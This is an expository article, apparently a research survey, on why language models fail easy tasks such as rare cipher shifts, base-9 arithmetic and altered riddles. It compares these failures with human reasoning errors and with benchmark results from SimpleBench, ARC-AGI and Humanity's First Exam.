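When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it often produced a well-known sentence. It decoded one message about a university professor as "To be or not to be". The formula predicts this error, since a model that learns almost nothing from the message must rely almost entirely on P(d).

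Frequency also affected counting. GPT-4 was more likely to count a list correctly when the answer was a common number such as 30 than when it was 29. To control for list length, the researchers paired numbers with close neighbours that were at most half as common, keeping the average length the same in both groups. The models still did much better on the common numbers.

Accuracy doesn't match frequency perfectly. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. C4 may differ from GPT-4's training data, which would explain the mismatch but also makes the prediction harder to test. Claude 3 Opus did well on some rare shifts, so it must have learned a more general method, though its accuracy still peaked at 13. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that learns statistically would probably do better on common tasks. The results therefore show the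 influence of training data more clearly than the influence of next-word prediction.

These comparisons rely on frequencies already present in the training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) controlled the frequency by mixing two artificial tasks into ordinary training text at chosen rates. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. This is stronger evidence that frequency itself matters, and it suggests that larger models need fewer examples to learn a task.

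### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1 to solve problems by writing out its reasoning, which could have removed these effects. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested the September 2024 preview of o1 on some of the same tasks.

| Task | GPT-4 (%) | o1 preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-13, most likely sentences | 51 | 92 |
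| Rot-13, least likely sentences | 13 | 47 |
| Joining first letters | 76 | 100 |
| Joining second letters | 3 | 99.9 |

The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared from GPT-4 to o1, but the difference between likely and unlikely answers remained. On the cipher, that difference grew from 38 points to 45 because o1 improved more on the likely sentences than on the unlikely ones.

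A model that gets nearly everything right can't show a difference between two tasks, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the task pairs harder. When every word in a list began with i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. When the sentences were unlikely, it decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens for second letters than for first letters, though its accuracy was almost equal. But for three of the five pairs, the number of tokens hardly differed.

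*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) included Atbash, a cipher that swaps a with z, b with y and so on. It is as simple as a shift cipher but less common in text. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better on it than GPT-4o, which suggests that reasoning helps with rare tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better still without a reasoning mode, so reasoning isn't the only way to improve on such tasks.

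*Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that automatically written instructions helped more with rare shifts than with common ones. The instructions covered what to do when counting went past the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting. The larger gain on rare shifts is partly expected, since models had less room to improve on common shifts, where they already did well.

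Reasoning models show the influence of likely answers in what they write. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) used ciphers whose correct solutions were random letters. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, often questioned its decoding because the result was nonsense, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 decoded its example correctly, but only after similarly objecting that the text "does not make sense in English". Checking whether a decoded message makes sense is normally a good idea, but here it led the models to treat correct work as suspect.

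Names are also hard to guess from context. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that every model, including DeepSeek-R1, made many errors on names in two of its ciphers. These errors fit the same explanation, although the paper attributes them to weak symbolic reasoning.

In April 2026 the programmer Al Sweigart gave several models a rot-13 message asking them to call him Christopher. He reports in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (2026) that even models set to answer instantly could read it, though a safety filter stopped the chat with Claude Opus 4.6. The message used the most common shift and ordinary English, so the test doesn't show whether 2026 models still do worse with a rare shift or an unlikely sentence.

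Rare inputs still affected some models in *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tested how well they judge grammar in sentences with the same structure but increasingly rare words. On one set of passive sentences, the average accuracy of six models fell from 91.4% with common words to 76.2% with the rarest, one of the largest drops. According to the paper, rare words can also make it less clear which sentence is grammatical, so not all of the drop reflects weaker knowledge of grammar.

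The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that a team at Arizona State University trained a model from scratch on letter shifts and similar tasks. The model's written step-by-step reasoning broke down when test problems differed moderately from the training examples. However, a model trained only on such exercises has had little chance to learn a general method, so this result is weak evidence about o1 or its successors.

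### Rules of thumb inside a model

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) intervened on the networks of four open models to see how they answered prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models' method was somewhere between recalling stored answers and following a general procedure like the column method that children learn.

The researchers began with activation patching. They ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and recorded the output of each component. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with the recorded one, and measured how far the probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38. A large shift means the component matters to the calculation. By repeating this for every component and many prompts, they identified a circuit, a small part of the network that does most of the calculation. In Llama 3 8B, a few components carry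 the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the later layers then produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the outputs of everything outside the circuit with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave to the correct answer.

The same technique showed that only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were needed in each of the later layers. A neuron here is a single number that the layer computes. The researchers plotted each neuron's value for many pairs of numbers and found simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind.

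Several rules can together produce an answer that none of them gives alone. Suppose one rule raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of results that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of results below 165. Only 158 fits all three, so it gets the highest total score.

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the model uses these rules, since a pattern in a neuron's activity doesn't prove that it does. When they set all the neurons for one rule to zero, accuracy on prompts that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, because other rules still favoured the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. These results are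 good evidence that the rules produce the answers.

Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons contributed less to the correct answer. The mistakes therefore didn't come from a shortage of rules. In saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training, the rules built up gradually. They already accounted for most of its correct arithmetic in the earliest copy studied, and there was no sign that they had replaced a different method.

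Rules like these would explain why GPT-4 could add almost perfectly in base 10 but not in base 9. A neuron that favours the right range of results in base 10 will often favour the wrong one in base 9. But Nikankin and colleagues didn't test other bases, and their models were smaller than GPT-4 and answered without written steps. The models also read each number up to a limit as a single token, and the researchers accept that a model given separate digits might use something closer to the column method.

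Models can also take shortcuts when they write out their steps. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) found that small models often produce their final answer by copying a number from a particular place in their working. The habit was present before developers trained the models to follow instructions, and that training strengthened it in at least one of them. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters copied more selectively, so the finding may not extend to larger models.

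### Memorising and learning at the same time

Memorisation and reasoning may not be the only two options, since models can also use rules of thumb. The two can also grow together, as Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ben were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight, and her claim that he is a knave would also be true, which is impossible. Ben is therefore a knave, so Ann told the truth and is a knight.

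If Ben says instead that at least one of them is a knave, the answer reverses. A knave couldn't say this, because it would be true, so Ben is a knight and Ann is a knave. A memorised answer to the first puzzle is therefore wrong for the second. The researchers used such changes to define a memorisation score:

memorisation score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after a change) / all puzzles

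The score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in their original form but fails after a change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those after a change, its score is 0.5. Unreliability also raises the score. A model that solves any version 70% of the time, with no memory of the puzzles, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Comparing the score on puzzles from the training set with the score on new ones is therefore more informative.

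Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The models' memorisation scores were higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on puzzles with eight people. But the models also got better at new puzzles, including those with more or fewer people than the puzzles they trained on. As Llama 3 8B memorised more of the training puzzles, it failed a smaller share of the altered versions of puzzles it had solved. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none.

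Llama 3 8B improved even when every answer in its training set contained at least one mistake, so memorising those answers can't explain the improvement. GPT-4o mini improved when at most half of its training answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

The new skill still depended on the usual rule that knights tell the truth. When the researchers redefined knights as people who always lie, the trained models got almost every puzzle wrong. Swapping the two labels doesn't change the logic, so these errors are much like the failures on counterfactual variants.

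Xie and colleagues then looked for a difference between recall and reasoning inside Llama 3 8B. They labelled a training puzzle as reasoned if the model could still solve it after a change, and as memorised if it couldn't. A simple classifier using the network's internal values ranked a reasoned puzzle above a memorised one 70% of the time, compared with 63% for a classifier that used only the text and 50% for chance. The network therefore contains some information about which puzzles it will solve consistently, but not enough to sort individual answers reliably. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that reasons can still make a mistake on the changed version.

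In a separate test, a classifier could tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. But the researchers measured this on the same 400 statements they had fitted the classifier to, and a classifier with thousands of inputs can fit that many almost by chance. The score was much lower before the model was trained on the puzzles, however, so the model had probably learned something about which statements were true.

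### Which easy tasks should fail?

If these accounts are right, models should struggle when an easy task is a rare version of a common one, or when the right answer is unusual and a similar wrong answer is common. The car wash question fits the second description, since people usually walk to places 50 metres away. The trivialised riddles fit it too, and models that remembered a riddle were indeed less likely to solve its altered version.

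Sorting is a better test, because the theory predicts a gap in one case and none in another. Text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. It mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, with descending slightly ahead. McCoy and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in GPT-4's accuracy:

| Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy (%) |
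|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 80 |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 32 |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 82 |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 80 |

GPT-4 did not also do worse on descending numbers, as it should have if sorting backwards were simply harder. How often an order is mentioned is only a rough guide to how many lists sorted that way the training data contained, but it would have to be a very inaccurate one to produce this pattern by chance.

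Frequency doesn't explain a failure reported in July 2026. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) gave leading models a string made up of two symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and asked them to repeat it exactly. Their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer strings. Models copy rare tokens less accurately, according to earlier work cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), but 0 and 1 are common tokens, and text contains a great deal of copying. Any particular long string of 0s and 1s is improbable, but so are nearly all the wrong answers, so no likelier answer displaces the correct one the way "own" displaces "owl".

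The researchers suspect that the cause is how models keep track of position. To find the 57th symbol, a model may look for the last few symbols it wrote and copy what came next, rather than count to 57. It can then easily lose its place, because a short run such as 0110 occurs many times in a long string. Models that the researchers built to represent text in two dimensions copied much more accurately. Unless those models were also trained more on copying, the improvement must come from the design of the network. McCoy and colleagues list a network's design among the things that shape its behaviour, but their predictions about common and rare text would not have identified this task as one where models fail.

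## Do people make the same mistakes?

People also repeat familiar answers and methods when a question calls for something else, as psychologists documented long before language models existed. If people make the same mistake as models, that mistake alone doesn't show that models lack an ability people have. A comparison therefore has to establish how often people make mistakes and whether they make them on the same questions.

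### When practice hides an easy solution

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out water with three unmarked jars of known sizes. The practice problems all had the same long solution: fill jar B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice. Later problems had a much shorter solution. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, used problems such as these:

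| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Goal | Long method (B − A − 2C) | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | Doesn't work |
| Test | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18 | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| Short method only | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | Gives 9, which is wrong | 14 − 8 = 6 |

Most people who had done Luchins's practice problems used the long method on the test problems, while almost everyone who hadn't done them used the short one. This is called the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a setting or attitude.

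Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied the number of practice problems students solved from 0 to 40. They excluded 16 students who already knew the jar problems, to avoid the human equivalent of contamination. After any practice, the other 81 solved two test problems, then one problem that only the short method solves, then two more test problems.

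| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both early test problems (%) | 76 | 22 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 7 |
| Solved the problem that needs the short method (%) | 95 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| Used the short method on both late test problems (%) | 95 | 89 | 73 | 60 | 38 | 29 |

The individual percentages are rough because the 81 students were split into six groups, but the overall effect is large. On the test problems, the habit led students to do extra work, but nearly all their answers were correct because the long method still works. The problem that needs the short method is more like a trivialised puzzle, because the practised solution gives a wrong answer. After 40 practice problems, 57% of students failed this problem.

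That one problem also helped many students drop the habit. After ten practice problems, none of them used the short method on both early test problems, but 60% did on the late ones. A warning could help too. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half used the short method on the remaining problems. Stricter instructions also modestly helped the small models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested.

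### Moses, and the price of a ball

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the first study of this Moses illusion. In that study, Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be impossible to answer, but they still answered 52.3% of the altered questions as if nothing were wrong. The wrong name has to be similar to the right one for the illusion to work, and the illusion disappeared when the question was about Nixon.

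People might notice the slip and answer the intended question to be helpful, which could also explain models' answers to trivialised puzzles. Reder and Kusbit tested this explanation in people by telling some to take every question literally and others to ignore small slips. If people noticed slips and then overlooked them, ignoring slips would take an extra step and should have been harder. Instead, the people told to ignore slips were faster and made fewer errors, which suggests that people often don't notice the slip at all.

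Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 20 altered and 20 ordinary questions, all with "can't say" as a possible answer. The students answered 49% of the altered questions as if they were unaltered. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the altered questions and 11% of the ordinary ones. Their selectivity was only about 0.29 by the measure that Li and colleagues applied to the car wash problem.

Some of these errors come from not knowing the fact behind the question, which students knew 69.7% of the time in a separate check. Paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort explains little of it.

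In the best-known trick question in this field, a bat and a ball are priced at $1.10 for the pair, with the bat $1.00 dearer, and the task is to find the price of the ball. If that price is x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. In the sample reported in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 28.3% of people answered correctly and 68.1% said 10 cents. According to *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, the wrong answer is tempting because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents.

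This error is more like the car wash mistake than a failure on an altered puzzle, because 10 cents isn't the answer to a famous original. People think of 10 cents when they see the numbers, and accept it without checking it against the second condition.

### When logic conflicts with belief

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave the same newly written logic problems to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2.

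Some of the problems were syllogisms, in which two statements are supposed to establish a third. An example is the argument that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. This is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Many people accept it anyway, but they are much less likely to accept an argument with the same logic that concludes that some students are professors. In an earlier study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

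On the new syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. Individual problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even after the researchers controlled for whether belief and logic agreed. This is better evidence of a resemblance than similar average scores, which two groups could get by making different mistakes.

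The effect of belief depended on the task's difficulty. In one easy task, people and models had to choose what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Both mostly chose the correct answer, that seas are smaller than puddles, and belief had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most people choose D but are more likely to add the 3 than the 7. They do much better when the rule is that drinkers must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16.

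Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a guess would be right one time in six. People did not score significantly above chance overall, though those who took longer did better. The models were generally more accurate than people, but their accuracy depended more on what the problem was about, and they gained more from realistic rules.

Later studies listed in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found similar belief effects in other kinds of logical inference. Similar errors don't show that people and models reach their answers in the same way. A model trained to predict text could favour believable conclusions because they are more common in text.

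### The dispute over letter strings

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outscored university students on most of their analogy problems. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. Some of the problems used strings of letters, such as asking what ijkl should become if abcd becomes abce. Most people say ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

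People discuss problems like this online, so GPT-3 might have learned from them. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) therefore put the alphabet in a random order, xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse, and made some steps two letters long. In one such problem, qahv becomes qahm, and the task is to change kwbf in the same way.

- Only the last letter of qahv changes, from v to m.
- In the new alphabet, v comes before g and then m, so the change is two places forward.
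- Two places after f is t (f, z, t), so the answer is kwbt.

Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet would answer kwbh.

The 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types. It did well on the other two, which required deleting a repeated letter or sorting letters. Only these two types have answers made up entirely of letters already in the string. According to Hodel and West, the original study's first author had expected people to find the altered problems much harder as well.

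In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested 263 paid online participants and three models. They altered the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or by replacing letters with symbols. They also made some problems more complex, for example by doubling every letter or reversing the string. The table averages the results over ordinary and altered alphabets.

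| Added complications | People (%) | GPT-3 (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet changed. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly with every alphabet. The gap between people and GPT-4 was therefore 30 points on the simplest problems but less than 7 on the hardest.

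### Was it only a counting problem?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the altered problems mostly test counting. To see that m is two places after v, a solver has to find their positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly. GPT-4 correctly gave the distance between two letters of the new alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

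They then let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. Without code, it solved 21.7% of the problems. Written reasoning raised its score but left it well below people's. With code, it did about as well as the 196 people they tested. When they told the same system not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code.

In a preprint of the reply (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), GPT-4 with code got 70 of 120 problems right, or 58%. It did equally well with a second new alphabet, so a leak of the first one can't explain the result. On one type of problem with two-letter steps, it got nine out of ten wrong. In all nine, it treated the step as one letter long instead of using code to measure it.

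Some of its other errors were arguably valid answers. Suppose xklyw becomes xylkw, and the task is to do the same to hrqaj. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the new alphabet, which gives jrqah. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the example, and gives haqrj. Of the 50 answers marked wrong, 23 followed an alternative rule that fitted the example. In Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data, the same was true of 39% of people's errors.

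The reply is good evidence that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule once it had the letters' positions, but it is a weaker response to the claim that the model relied on familiar material. GPT-4 doesn't need to count in the ordinary alphabet, because it has learned from text that m follows l. It has to count only when the order is unfamiliar, and people managed that without code.

Counting also can't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results, which came from three-by-three grids of digits with one entry missing. In a grid with the rows 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 _, for example, the answer is 5. Webb and colleagues introduced these puzzles in 2023. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed Webb and colleagues' original result on the puzzles with a different model.

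| Version of the grid | People (%) | GPT-3.5 (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the gap at the bottom right | 71.5 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| Gap in a random position | 77.1 | 48.0 | 47.7 |

GPT-4 outscored people when the missing entry was in its usual position, but it lost that lead when the entry was moved, and its score fell by 33 points. It could still find the gap, as it correctly located the missing entry in all nine positions of a simple grid. The drop shows that its skill depended on the usual layout, though the result for symbols shows that not every unfamiliar change caused a failure. All these models came before reasoning modes, so the scores are historical, but the dispute about how to interpret them also applies to newer tests.

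### What a fair comparison needs

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A person who knows how to multiply can still get an answer wrong when tired or rushed. Tests measure performance, so a gap in scores between people and models shows a difference in competence only if both had a reasonable chance to do the task.

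People and models need the same instructions for a fair comparison. In the letter-string studies, people first saw a sample problem and its solution, while the models usually got only the question. This difference may matter a great deal, since a single solved sum made GPT-4 far more accurate in base 8. However, Lewis and Mitchell tried several prompts for the models and reported the best one, which gave the models an advantage that people didn't have.

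*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* describes a test that gave people and models the same text. GPT-4 scored 83.3% at picking the object that usually goes with another, such as a ruler with a compass, and 75.9% at picking an unusual object that could do a job. The models did worse than people on the second task. The researchers asked each question with the options in all six possible orders, because the order could change a model's answer.

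A fair comparison also requires that people and models have comparable aids and time. In the main test in the reply by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 had to give only its answer, while people had several minutes for six problems and could look back at the alphabet. GPT-4 was then allowed to use code, an aid that people lacked, so neither condition exactly matched the human one. Time pressure hurts people too. When Luchins told 98 schoolchildren that their speed would count towards their grades, only three solved the jar problem that needs the short method, compared with about 42% without the pressure.

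The people compared with a model have to be paying attention, so Lewis and Mitchell included two simple questions to catch careless participants and rejected four people who failed them. Their participants did better on the simplest original letter strings than the 57 students in the 2023 study. A claim that a model has reached "human level" can therefore depend on which people the researchers tested.

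*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tests seven models on 12 classic reasoning tasks, repeating each task ten times because the models' answers vary from run to run. People normally answer such a task once, and they would remember it if asked again. It is fair to compare the average of a group of people with a model's average over ten runs, but not with its best result.

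The choice of questions can decide whether people or models do better. Many tests on which models do badly contain only questions that some model had already failed, which favors people. The Moses question, the bat-and-ball problem and the Wason task favor models in much the same way, because they became famous for the mistakes people make on them.

Finally, the questions should require little besides the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues make this point about counting, and compare it with the care psychologists take when they test young children or animals. A child may fail a reasoning test because the instructions are too long to remember.

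### Is base 9 harder for people too?

Adults who learned arithmetic in base 10 would almost certainly find base 9 harder. To add 38 and 47 in base 9, they would probably start with 8 + 7 = 15, as in base 10. They would then have to convert 15 into one nine and six, an extra step where they could make a mistake, before writing 6 and carrying 1. The next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 86.

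Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse under changed rules when time is short, but not necessarily when they have enough time to think and check. They present this as a hypothesis, without human scores to support it. They also acknowledge that their models may not have had enough room to work through the problems. Including solved examples in the prompt partly addresses this concern, but GPT-4 still did worse in base 9 than in base 10 with them.

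A fair test would give people and models the same explanation of base 9 and the same number of solved examples. People would have paper and unlimited time, and models would be free to write out their steps. Neither would have a calculator or code. The base-10 sums would need as many carries as the base-9 ones. The useful result would then be how much further the model's score falls than people's:

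excess drop = (model's default score − model's variant score) − (people's default score − people's variant score)

If the altered task is simply harder, people's accuracy falls too, and subtracting their drop from the model's removes the shared part. GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit addition was 59.6 points lower in base 9 than in base 10. If people's accuracy fell by 10 points, GPT-4's excess drop would be about 50 points. For difficulty alone to explain the whole drop, people with paper and plenty of time would have to get most two-digit sums in base 9 wrong. That seems implausible for adults who understand carrying, but it needs testing.

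On the digit grids, GPT-4's score fell 33.3 points when the gap moved, while people's rose 5.6, so the excess drop is 38.9 points. The human scores show that the altered grids were no harder for people, so greater difficulty can't explain GPT-4's result. The excess drop is less useful when a score is close to 0% or 100%, because the score can't go much further in that direction.

### Errors in the same direction and in opposite ones

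People and models both tend to give wrong answers that are familiar or believable. Both accept invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, and both can answer the usual form of a question after it has been changed. But models can miss larger changes. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often overlook the wrong name, but they notice it when the name is Nixon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still planned five river crossings after writing that everything fitted in the boat.

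Other changes affect models but hardly affect people. In one set of 18 problems, GPT-4 had to pick which of two stories better matched a third. It was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second. Lewis and Mitchell tested both orders again and found that order strongly affected GPT-4 but had no effect on people.

People mostly went wrong on riddles by taking real ones literally, while models went wrong by finding tricks in plain questions. Models also over-applied hidden constraints more often than the human raters did. Practice may explain part of this difference, because the riddles were probably much more familiar to the models than to the people. Students who had just solved 40 jar problems also missed an easy solution that almost everyone without that practice found. Fascendini and colleagues didn't test people who had read hundreds of trick riddles,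 so it is unclear whether such people would also start to find tricks in plain questions.

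## Do the failures disappear as models improve?

Companies have replaced most of the models in the experiments described so far, and the newer models answer many of the same questions correctly. A failure can disappear for three reasons. The model may have learned the general skill, the question may have become so well known that its answer entered the training data, or the model may still lack the skill but compensate by writing out its reasoning or running code.

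A correct answer to the old question looks the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to write new variants after the model's training data ends and test some of them with reasoning and tools switched off.

| How the failure ended | Known question | Fresh variants | Fresh variants without reasoning or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the general skill | Right | Right | Right |
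| The question entered the training data | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Reasoning or a tool gets round the problem | Right | Right | Often wrong |

This works only if the variants are no harder than the original. The first two explanations also overlap, because a model trained on hundreds of questions like the viral one may handle new variants of it but fail on less similar questions.

Nezhurina and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly every version of the published puzzle about Alice's brother but did much worse on their similar, unpublished puzzle about Alice and Bob. Training data contamination could explain the difference, though the unpublished puzzle may also be slightly harder.

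In July 2026, GPT-5.4 was still wrong about half the time on questions similar to the car wash question, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. Those two models' success looks more like a general skill.

### SimpleBench

For almost two years, people did better than every model on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning. Its 213 multiple-choice questions each have six options and cover space and time, social situations and misleading wording. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *SimpleBench* that each score is the average of five runs. Each model is told in the standard prompt that it always picks "the most realistic answer".

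The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, who each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, according to *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the web browser company Tabbit.

OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, which reported at the time that people outperformed all 13 models it had tested. By June 2026, Claude Fable had reached 81.9%, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%, as Doroshenko noted in a newsletter. The SimpleBench site still presented Fable's score as evidence that people were ahead. SimpleBench's makers have since crossed out that claim, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in a subtitle comparing human reasoning with frontier models.

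According to Tabbit, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on the leaderboard as of 8 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The human score is too imprecise to show whether people or the best models do better. Nine people answered 25 questions each, so the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 89% from chance alone, and differences between people would widen it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6% and Fable 5.1's 86.6% both fall within that range. The prompt may also help the models a little, since being asked for the most realistic answer could alert them that some tempting answers are unrealistic.

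The rise from 41.7% to 86.6% is far too large for these doubts to matter. But SimpleBench doesn't pair its questions with fresh variants or compare scores with and without reasoning, so the rise alone can't show which of the three explanations is right.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI series as puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. On 4 December 2026 the organisers announced a winning score of 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes,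 2026) adds that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. At launch, every leading model scored below 1%, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and up to 99.9% with software that kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with software that keeps its reasoning in this way.

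The choice of software mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with the standard software and 96.7% with the other software. A model can therefore fail a test because the software around it discards its earlier work, and changing that software can fix the failure without changing the model.

The description "easy for people" can also overstate how well people do. ARC Prize writes that people can solve all the ARC-AGI-3 games, but OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the measure used for models, which depends partly on how many actions a player takes. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the official human score of 100% should be about 53%.

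### How Google built Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. The questions in 79 families are about pictures, and those in the other 57 contain only text.

Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of 23 simple skills from widely shared posts about AI mistakes, and wrote new questions that each tested one skill. A question had to be easy to explain and easy for a person without special knowledge, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it in four tries. This left 321 seed questions.

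The variants change names, the order of clauses or the picture, and some also change the instruction. In the neon sign family, the seed is about the colour of the second letter of each word, and the variants are about third letters, vowels and second consonants. Finding the second consonant takes slightly more work than finding the second letter, so the questions in a family aren't always equally easy.

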